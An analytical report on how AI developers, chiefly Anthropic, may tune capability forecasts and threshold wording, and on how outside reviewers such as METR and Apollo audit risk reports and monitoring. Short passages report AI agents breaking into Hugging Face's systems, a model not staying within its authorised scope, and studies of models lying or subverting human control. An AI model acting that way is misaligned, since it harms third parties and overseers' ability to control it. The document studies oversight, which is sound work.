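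A published result looks the same in all of these cases, and often the analyst doesn't know what she would have done if the answer had been different. Uneven checking is probably the most common way to tune a model without noticing. People search an unwelcome result for mistakes and accept a welcome one, so the mistakes that remain tend to favour the welcome answer. A reviewer can rarely establish motive, but can often find out who saw which result, when they saw it, and what they changed afterwards.

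### Four premises

A developer's reassuring result is weaker evidence than the same result from a specification fixed in advance if four conditions hold: the developer gains from one answer, defensible specifications give different answers, the developer sees results before choosing a specification, and outsiders don't see the specifications it discarded. The result may still be correct.

A commenter on the 2024 LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* wrote that a chief executive is "hugely incentivized to decide to deploy models", since holding back might endanger the company. That incentive applies less to the AI research threshold than it used to, because crossing it no longer stops a training run by itself. But staying below it still has advantages, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires an outside review of a heavily redacted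 risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. According to The Next Web, the trust had not asked for a review of the August report, so whether one was compulsory depended on Anthropic's own determination of whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Different specifications give different results, as with the slope ratio for Mythos Preview, which ranged from 1.86 to 4.28. The difference matters only if the results fall on both sides of the threshold. If every defensible specification puts a model well below the threshold, the developer gains nothing by choosing among them. A reviewer can check this with a specification curve.

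Since at least October 2024, Anthropic has been fairly free to choose its methods after seeing results. That month, it stopped using evaluations specified in advance and began to require a general argument that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion disputed how much this changed, arguing that the old policy had not fully specified any evaluation or suggested that Anthropic would design its tests before a training run. If so, Anthropic had the same freedom under the earlier policy. Its standing methods, such as the list of benchmarks behind its capability index, limit the choice somewhat.

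The premise about discarded specifications is only partly true. Anthropic published the results for all three breakpoints, but not the elasticity behind its progress multiplier or the number of false alarms in its walk-forward test. Insiders can see more, but the July revision cut promised access to the unredacted risk report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

Almost every researcher prefers some answer, and an outside critic can pick the most alarming specification as easily as a developer can pick the most reassuring one. The possibility of tuning is therefore a reason for everyone to adopt better procedures rather than a reason to disbelieve developers. A reader should discount a result more when the analyst had more specifications to choose from.

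### What selection costs in evidence

Suppose a specification gives a reassuring answer for 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A reassuring answer is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. After seeing a reassuring answer, a reader multiplies the odds that the model is safe by this likelihood ratio.

Suppose the developer tries five such specifications with independent errors and publishes the most reassuring result. At least one specification will give a reassuring result for practically every safe model (1 − 0.1⁵), but also for 67% of unsafe ones (1 − 0.8⁵). The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5. The last column below shows the effect on a reader who started with a 20% probability that the model was unsafe.

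| Specifications tried | Reassuring report if safe | Reassuring report if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Probability unsafe after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% | 2.8 | 8% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 67% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89% | 1.1 | 18% |

The developer in the earlier example, which should hold back at 10%, could go ahead after one reassuring result from a specification fixed in advance, but should hold back if that result was the most reassuring of three or more. Readers who don't know about the other attempts will think the probability is 5% in every row.

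Independent specifications are close to the worst case. Real specifications share most of their data, so their errors overlap. If all five always gave the same answer, publishing the best one would leave the ratio at 4.5, but the other four would add no support.

Publishing all five results is much more informative. If the errors are independent, getting exactly four reassuring results is about 51 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. Getting three is only 1.4 times as likely, and getting two is 25 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one. If the developer publishes only the most reassuring result, readers can't tell these cases apart.

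The same arithmetic makes alarming reports from such a developer very informative. A single specification is 8 times as likely to give an alarming answer for an unsafe model as for a safe one. If the developer would have published any reassuring result out of five, an alarming report means all five were alarming, which is 8⁵, or about 33,000, times as likely for an unsafe model. Nobody should take that figure literally, but it is a good reason to give more weight to a developer's admissions than to its reassurances, at least when the developer has nothing to gain from the alarm.

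### Evidence from science and banking

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) tested how much defensible analyses can differ when nobody has a stake in the answer. They gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in all, the same data on football players and referees, and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for players with dark skin) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds), with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant positive effect. The analysts' expertise and prior beliefs did not explain the differences.

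Someone who wanted to report "no clear effect" could therefore have chosen from nine competent analyses. But no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so choosing among the teams' analyses could not have supported that conclusion. The study shows how much the choice of analysis can change a conclusion, but it doesn't measure how often people choose an analysis to get the conclusion they prefer.

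Banking provides better evidence on that point. Regulators require banks to hold capital in proportion to the risk of their assets. Since the Basel II rules of the 2000s, they have let many banks estimate that risk with their own models, and a lower estimate saves the bank money.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied loans in Germany, where banks moved to internal models one portfolio at a time. During the transition, the same bank had loans under both its own model and the standard rules, which allowed a comparison within banks. The banks systematically under-reported risk where they used their own models, and those with more to gain under-reported it more. An earlier version of the paper found that the estimated default probabilities were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. It also found that the banks charged higher interest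 on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk missing from their regulatory figures.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examined trading losses at 18 large banks from 2002 to 2012. Each bank reported its value at risk, the daily loss it expected to exceed on one day in a hundred. Losses should breach an accurate figure about 0.6 times in a quarter of about 63 trading days. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had more than one additional breach in the next quarter. Low equity makes capital expensive, so banks under-reported most when they had the most to gain. A market shock could both reduce equity and cause breaches, so the paper also used a jump in Basel's penalty schedule that changes the benefit of under-reporting, and the result supported the same explanation.

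JPMorgan's 2012 change of risk model shows how an incentive and a mistake can combine. In January, a credit derivatives portfolio pushed the bank's chief investment office over its value-at-risk limit. The office thought the existing model was too conservative and had a new one ready. According to a US Senate investigation, the new model cut the office's value-at-risk at the end of the month from $132 million to $66 million. The portfolio went on to lose at least $6.2 billion, and the bank returned to the old model in May.

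JPMorgan's own task force later found that staff ran the new model by copying and pasting between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. The task force also found signs that the bank's model reviewers had rushed under pressure to approve the model and may have been more willing to overlook its flaws. The formula looks like an honest mistake, but if it had doubled the estimated volatility, someone would very likely have found it within days.

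The banking results don't transfer directly to AI. A bank's capital requirement follows mechanically from its model, so a bank has a stronger incentive to tune its model than Anthropic does. But researchers can catch under-reporting by banks because loans default and trades lose money often, whereas there is no record of catastrophes to compare with a catastrophe estimate. The interest rates suggest that a reviewer could also compare the figures in a developer's safety case with those it uses when an underestimate would cost it money, such as the forecasts of AI output behind its plans for hiring and computing power.

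### The rewritten weapons threshold

The clearest case for suspicion in the AI record is Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* set out one test in February 2026, and the company replaced that test on 26 May.

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI can do | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
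| Whom it helps | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| Possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The change made the test of harm easier to meet but the test of ability stricter, since a model can help a great deal without replacing one of the few hundred people whose expertise is the main barrier. Anthropic said it made the change to better track "the threat model of concern".

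About two weeks later, Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances, but concluded that it fell short of the new threshold, in "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. The model would probably have met the test of help under the February wording. It is unclear whether it would have met the test of harm, because Anthropic didn't say whether the weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19. In its August risk report, according to The Next Web, Anthropic similarly thought its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the rewritten threshold. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty".

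If Anthropic rewrote the threshold to avoid adding safeguards, it gained little. Its plan for models over the threshold is to extend its existing protections to more uses, and it did much of this anyway. It released Fable 5 with new classifiers that block advanced biology research, and planned to give only vetted users access to Mythos 5's full biology abilities.

The rewrite may instead have spared the company some embarrassment. Its risk reports must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard of protection it recommends to the whole industry. For novel weapons, the standard is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to obtain the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic conceded that a determined and sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining those of Mythos 5. But the company published that concession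 itself, so it was not hiding the weakness.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording ignores ways of helping that don't involve replacing an expert. He expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change or get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed if it is obviously dangerous but technically falls short. The treatment of Mythos 5 fits the second prediction quite well. He still wants developers to honour thresholds that they have come to think are mistaken, because people in a hurry to release a model will always find reasons why a threshold shouldn't count.

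### The amended AI research threshold

In February, Anthropic defined the AI research threshold as a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. On 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities, and described the change as minor. (The policy's changelog is a little more candid, and mentions "some substantive changes" to how the company applies the threshold.)

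The choice of reading mattered a great deal. Five days later, Anthropic reported the staff poll in which Mythos Preview raised productivity about fourfold. That answer would have put the company over the threshold on the productivity reading, whereas Anthropic's estimate on the progress reading was below two. The poll took place in March, so the clarification's drafters could have known its result. But the February sentence is about progress, not productivity, so the clarification follows its plain meaning, and an honest drafter would probably have written the same thing.

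The change of baseline has received less attention and gives Anthropic more discretion. The February wording used a fixed period, 2018 to 2024. The July wording has two baselines. Anthropic has to estimate one and select the other, which is the fastest past rate without significant AI contributions. That selection depends on when Anthropic thinks those contributions became significant.

Whether a developer's progress counts as doubled can depend on the baseline an analyst chooses. The industry-wide slopes from Ho and colleagues are 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. If the analyst uses the earlier pace as the baseline, doubling means 0.70 units a year. If she decides that AI contributed little to the faster period and uses that pace instead, doubling means 1.38. A developer improving by one unit a year would meet the first standard but fall well short of the second.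 The new weapons threshold avoids this problem because it measures a team's abilities against what it could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Other parts of the July text make the threshold easier to meet. Anthropic relied on one of them, the word "expect", when it declared in November that the threshold had been met. If anyone intended the amendments to keep Anthropic below the threshold, they worked for only about four months.

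Even so, the amendment procedure is weak. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and they also propose changes to the policy that defines the thresholds. The board must approve those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so the rules allow it to change a threshold while it is assessing a model against that threshold.

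### Weighing the record

The new test of weapons capability, the April clarification and the decision to follow up only the survey answers that implied higher risk all leaned towards reassurance. If each choice was equally likely to lean either way, all three would lean towards reassurance by chance one time in eight, and critics tend to collect the choices that do. Each choice also had a reasonable justification. The pattern is suspicious enough to justify better procedures, but it is weak evidence of intent.

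Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic published a slope ratio of 4.3 alongside the 1.86, and raised its misalignment rating in August as a precaution. It also published Mythos 5's complaint that Anthropic had redacted an incident the model considered among the most informative about alignment. According to The Next Web, the model thought the incident could have been included in abstract form. Publishing the complaint is to Anthropic's credit, but readers still can't see the incident.

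Most of these disclosures did little harm to the developers that made them. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly when it raised the rating. A developer that wanted to look candid could make such admissions at little risk, so they are weaker evidence than a decision that hurts its own interests.

OpenAI made a more expensive decision in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Reuters report citing The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The decision suggests that OpenAI does not always tune its assessments until a release looks safe. But the model's failure was clear, so the decision is weak evidence about borderline cases, where the company has more room for choice and outsiders are less likely to hear about it.

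Nobody has publicly documented an AI developer deliberately tuning a capability forecast or a risk model. METR found a miscounted answer, leading wording and one-sided follow-ups in Anthropic's February survey, but no sign that these were deliberate. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the developers hold most of the records that would show deliberate tuning. Researchers were able to detect the German banks' under-reporting because they could compare the banks' estimates with thousands of actual defaults.

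### Reasons to overstate capability

Developers also have reasons to make their models look more powerful. Customers and investors pay for capability, and skilled researchers want to work where progress is fastest. A frightening estimate can also be commercially useful. Anthropic gave Fable 5 classifiers that restrict help with building frontier language models because it worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. The worry may be sincere, but a high estimate of how much Claude accelerates AI research helps justify a restriction that also hinders competitors.

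A company can therefore want one number to be high and another to be low. A fourfold productivity uplift is good advertising, while a progress multiplier below two kept the company under its threshold. Both figures can be true because of the unpublished elasticity. Nothing suggests that anyone chose the elasticity for this purpose, but a reviewer should look hardest at a parameter that lets a company report both a flattering figure and a reassuring one from the same poll.

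This also complicates the November announcement that Anthropic had met the threshold. As an admission by a company that would rather stay below the threshold, the announcement is strong evidence. But it appeared in a filing for a stock-market listing, where it serves both as a warning of risk and as a claim to have the technology that investors most want. The filing is still better evidence than an advertisement, because securities law punishes companies for exaggerating their prospects as well as for concealing risks. When incentives conflict like this, a reader can't assume that the true figure is worse than the published one.

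### Fixing the specification first

The most direct remedy is to choose the specification before seeing the result. For the slope ratio, before scoring its next model, Anthropic could publish the benchmarks it will use, the rule for placing the breakpoint, how it will treat cheating, and the ratio at which it would act. One reassuring result would then have its full likelihood ratio of 4.5.

Medicine provides some evidence that requiring researchers to declare their main outcome in advance makes it harder to tune results to a preferred conclusion. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when this was not required, 17 of 30 trials (57%) reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when it was, 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other things changed over the same years, including the standard treatments that new ones had to beat, so the requirement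 may not explain the whole drop.

Developers can get around pre-specification. Staff may see early versions of a model before they register the analysis, and someone who knows the field can guess which specification will give the most favorable result. Developers therefore have to register the analysis before internal use begins, which for Mythos Preview would have meant before 24 February. They should also register the thresholds. If Anthropic amends a threshold while a model is already in use, it could judge that model by the old wording as well as the new. The extra assessment would take only a few paragraphs, and would have shown whether the May rewrite changed the verdict on Mythos 5.

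Readers could use a log of every run to see which row of the likelihood table applies. Software can record each analysis automatically, with the time and the result. But a log misses choices that an analyst makes without running anything. An analyst who sees on a chart that the last point is unusually high may choose a breakpoint that favors their preferred conclusion, and the log will show only one run.

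The developer and the reviewer could also agree on five reasonable specifications before either sees a result, then draw one at random, which keeps the ratio at 4.5. A better option is to run all five and count the model as safe only if at least four indicate that it is. With independent errors, 92% of safe models would pass and only 0.7% of unsafe ones, for a ratio of about 137. Overlapping errors would make the ratio much lower, but the rule would still prevent anyone from picking the answer, including reviewers, who may have reputations for finding problems.

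### Floors

Bank regulators concluded that they could not check every internal model, so they limited what a bank could gain from a favourable one. Under the Basel rules agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's own models give $50 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion, so it gains nothing by tuning its models to produce a figure lower than that.

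An AI version of the floor would need a standard method, and its effect would depend on details that someone has to choose. If Greenblatt's formula were the standard, a fourfold uplift in productivity would give a progress multiplier of 1.75, and 72.5% of that is 1.27. The multiplier of 1.3 implied by Anthropic's remarks in April would have passed. But a multiplier of 1 means no speed-up, so it makes more sense to apply the floor to the gain above 1. The minimum would then be 1.54, and Anthropic would have had to raise its figure. Both minimums are below the threshold of two.

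Verbal ratings could have floors too. A developer might agree not to rate a threat below "low" for a year after finding that a safeguard against it had been switched off.

Floors are crude because a bank at the floor gets no credit for making its assets safer, and may prefer riskier assets if the standard method counts them the same. A developer whose rating cannot go below "low" would also have less reason to improve its safeguards. A floor is therefore most useful where reviewers can't check the risk model, and a developer that lets them check it could earn a lower floor.

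### When fixed tests go out of date

When Anthropic dropped fixed tests in October 2024, it argued that they may miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold requires. It had also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Models had saturated many of its best tests by 2026, which supports this objection. GovAI thinks more generally that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

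A specification only needs to last for one report. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and could fix its methods for each one in advance. It could still change them before the report came out, as medical researchers amend a trial's protocol, if it dated the change, gave the reason, and reported the result under both versions. Fixing a method for six months prevents selection as well as fixing it permanently does, because either way the developer can't choose the method after seeing the result.

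Fixed rules also let a company identify where it departed from them, and let readers judge those departures. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its old policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, replaced the tasks named in the policy with ones it considered stronger, and run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The last departure could have made models look weaker than they were, although Anthropic thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely.

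The developer also needs a rule for when a test saturates before a replacement is ready. Anthropic currently relies on its staff's judgement in this case, which leaves the most room for tuning. It could instead commit in advance to assuming that the model may have the capability until a new test, chosen before anyone has run the model on it, rules it out. Some harmless models would then get safeguards they don't need, and the expense would give the company a reason to build the next test early.

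## What reviewers may see, say and compel

Fixing a method in advance makes a forecast more credible only if someone outside the company can check that the company followed it. In 2026, outside reviewers did this work by invitation. Companies chose which records to show them and negotiated how much of their findings the reviewers could publish, and hardly anyone could compel the companies to show more.

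### Checking an argument and building another

An external reviewer criticises the developer's own argument, while an independent assessor chooses the question, gathers evidence and reaches a separate estimate. A reviewer can show that a conclusion rests on poor evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's survey of 16 staff, but tends to work from the developer's list of dangers. An assessor can start from a different list but needs far more access.

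METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, independently assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have begun operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Because the exercise covered companies rather than particular models, METR can repeat it without waiting for a release.

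No company had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits in response. But the companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR disclosed these changes only where it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, explaining that its work depends on good relations with the companies.

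Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the facts about it. Suppose six companies had joined, each had a one-in-three chance of an alarming private report, and every company with such a report left. Readers would typically see the four milder cases and never learn of the other two. This is the same selection effect as publishing only the best of several specifications. Nothing suggests that any company left, and METR could rule out the problem next time by naming the participants at the start.

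METR's assessment at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, combined a review with a fresh estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, compute and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR used the benchmark data to calculate its own slope ratio, and found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's own figure, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR attributed the difference to the unreleased models in its data, so access moved the estimate closer to the threshold of two.

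Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR, an outsider, had therefore rerun a developer's forecast and published results on both sides of the threshold. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended on Anthropic for much of its data.

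Readers can't repeat the exercise because of Anthropic's redactions. METR could disclose that material had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't free to discuss. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that an explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a second reviewer, who could check METR's analysis under the same confidentiality terms.

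### What each test needs

| Test | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| Refit a capability trend | Scores, dates and settings for every model, including unreleased ones, and the fitting code |
| Check the scores | The models, the test questions, and compute to rerun a sample |
| Check a staff survey | The questionnaire, each answer before and after follow-up, and private interviews |
| Recalculate a progress multiplier | The formula, the elasticity, and spending on staff and compute |
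| Look for tuning | A dated, automatic log of every run, and the drafts of any amended threshold |
| Test a claim about hidden motives | The model, its unedited reasoning and its training records |

Reviewers can refit a trend, recount a survey and recalculate a multiplier without access to a model. The elasticity behind Anthropic's April multiplier is a single number, and the scores and dates behind the slope ratio would fit on a page. Developers can therefore show reviewers most of a capability forecast with much less security risk than handing over a model.

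Checking the scores takes compute, but a reviewer can check just a sample. If three of the 25 scores in the earlier version of Anthropic's index were wrong, rerunning five at random would catch at least one wrong score about half the time, and rerunning ten would catch at least one about 80% of the time.

Developers can simply publish some data. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, a post on his blog thezvi, that in November OpenAI published a record of how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI proposed it as a way to track the pace of progress and asked other developers to publish their own records. Anyone can fit a trend to such a record, but OpenAI still chooses which training runs to include in its own.

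In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how far an auditor can trade one resource for another. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how deeply the auditor could access a model, how many queries it could make, and how large it was (their measure of compute). When the auditor had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, extra queries and compute helped more than deeper access. But access to the model's internal layers was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to a different one.

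In the third task, the auditor had to distinguish lies from honest replies given by four large language models. Initial access to the internal layers helped a great deal, but deeper access added little, and extra data and compute gave modest gains. On types of lies the auditor had not trained on, more compute helped, but deeper access did not always help.

None of these tasks involved a forecast, and the classifiers in the first two were tiny. Still, the manipulation result is relevant to the problem of tuning. If a reviewer suspects that a developer has selected its evidence, seeing more of that evidence helps less than seeing how the developer produced it. A log of discarded runs may be more useful than several more summaries. Goyal and colleagues say their method could be extended to documentation and logs, so someone could test this.

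Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline. AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more non-public information, less reliance on company statements and a view of the whole organisation. Only at AAL-4 can auditors rule out material deception by the company, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. (Some of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out assessments of this kind.)

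By that standard, no reviewer can currently certify that a developer has not deliberately tuned its forecast. After its 2025 sabotage review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith and that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own metrics instead of validating the company's, and findings to lapse when their assumptions stop holding. When METR began its formal review of the February research chapter on 6 March, Anthropic's staff had already been using an early version of the much stronger Mythos Preview for ten days. METR's conclusions applied only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so they were already out of date for Anthropic's internal use when METR wrote them.

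### The terms of the February review

Anthropic gave a small team at METR a supplementary document with the survey questions, some results of its internal monitoring for acceleration, and an internal review of the risk report. The two sides discussed it in a shared Slack channel. METR received only summaries of the one-sided follow-up conversations. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of its report. For the 2025 sabotage review, by contrast, METR saw drafts with and without the redactions.

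A mutual nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its review to Anthropic before publication, mainly so that Anthropic could remove sensitive information. METR could have disclosed that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic made none. Anthropic also had a general veto over publication because the process was still a pilot. METR wants future agreements to exclude such a veto.

A veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, since a reviewer may soften criticism to avoid provoking a veto. METR publicly concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which suggests that METR did not soften its criticism much. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

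METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and the finished versions on 27 April, 81 days after the release of Opus 4.6 and 20 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The review came too late to affect the release it was about, but it could still improve the risk report and later surveys.

### Reviewers inside the companies

In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic announced its first arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.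 This programme is separate from METR's November assessment of research speed.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what reviewers could publish, so the evaluators seem to have negotiated more freedom to publish.

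METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at that level, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is working with Anthropic on arrangements for model evaluations and adversarial testing.

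OpenAI had tried a smaller version between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the reviewers saw internal code and documents and could speak to some technical staff, but were escorted and used devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The reviewers could not disclose whether it had done so. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify this.

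On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and plans a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

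All four deal with how models behave and whether safeguards work. Their results could test premises of a risk model, such as the claim that staff would detect sabotage. None is responsible for checking a capability forecast or a decision that a model falls below a threshold.

| Engagement | People and time | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February research chapter | Small team, about seven weeks | General veto, never used |
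| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Two people, three weeks | Redactions that reviewers could not disclose |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | About two and a half full-time staff, 11 weeks | Redactions that METR could disclose |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Six people | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

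Critics said that OpenAI's terms fell short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. The report, carried as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also gives OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

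A company that approves interviewees can skew the evidence without telling anyone what to say, much as Anthropic's one-sided follow-ups could only lower the count of worrying answers. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it makes interviews less useful for learning how the company made a decision, since often no document records the reason.

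A small team can also make only limited use of wide access. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three outside researchers then investigated for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation covered seven agreed questions and that the researchers could not query the main model involved. The researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, compared with less than four for the Hugging Face investigation. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks that even six embedded people will spend most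 of their capacity keeping up with the documents.

### Money and dependence

METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's free tokens mostly for data analysis. The tokens are a modest benefit. The need for future access probably puts more pressure on METR, because a company that dislikes a review can decline the next one.

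Other reviewers have closer commercial ties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks like contract work. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but Faculty's owner, Accenture, has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients. Such a tie gives the reviewer something to lose, though it doesn't show that a finding is biased.

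Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships, that audits use standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. But OpenAI and Anthropic still choose their own reviewers, so even an honest reviewer may have been chosen because the company found it acceptable.

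### Who can order a review

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an external review but had not done so for the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says the trust should do so at least next time. METR reviewed the chapters on automated research and misalignment, and SecureBio reviewed the weapons chapter, all at Anthropic's invitation. A request from the trust would still have been useful, because a company can set the terms of an invitation or withdraw it, but the policy requires Anthropic to comply with the trust.

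The policy also requires an outside review when a model is over the AI research threshold, but this rule has been unclear since November. Anthropic based its determination on expected models, not Mythos 5.2, so unless it clarifies the rule, it could argue that a report on Mythos 5.2 alone doesn't need an outside review.

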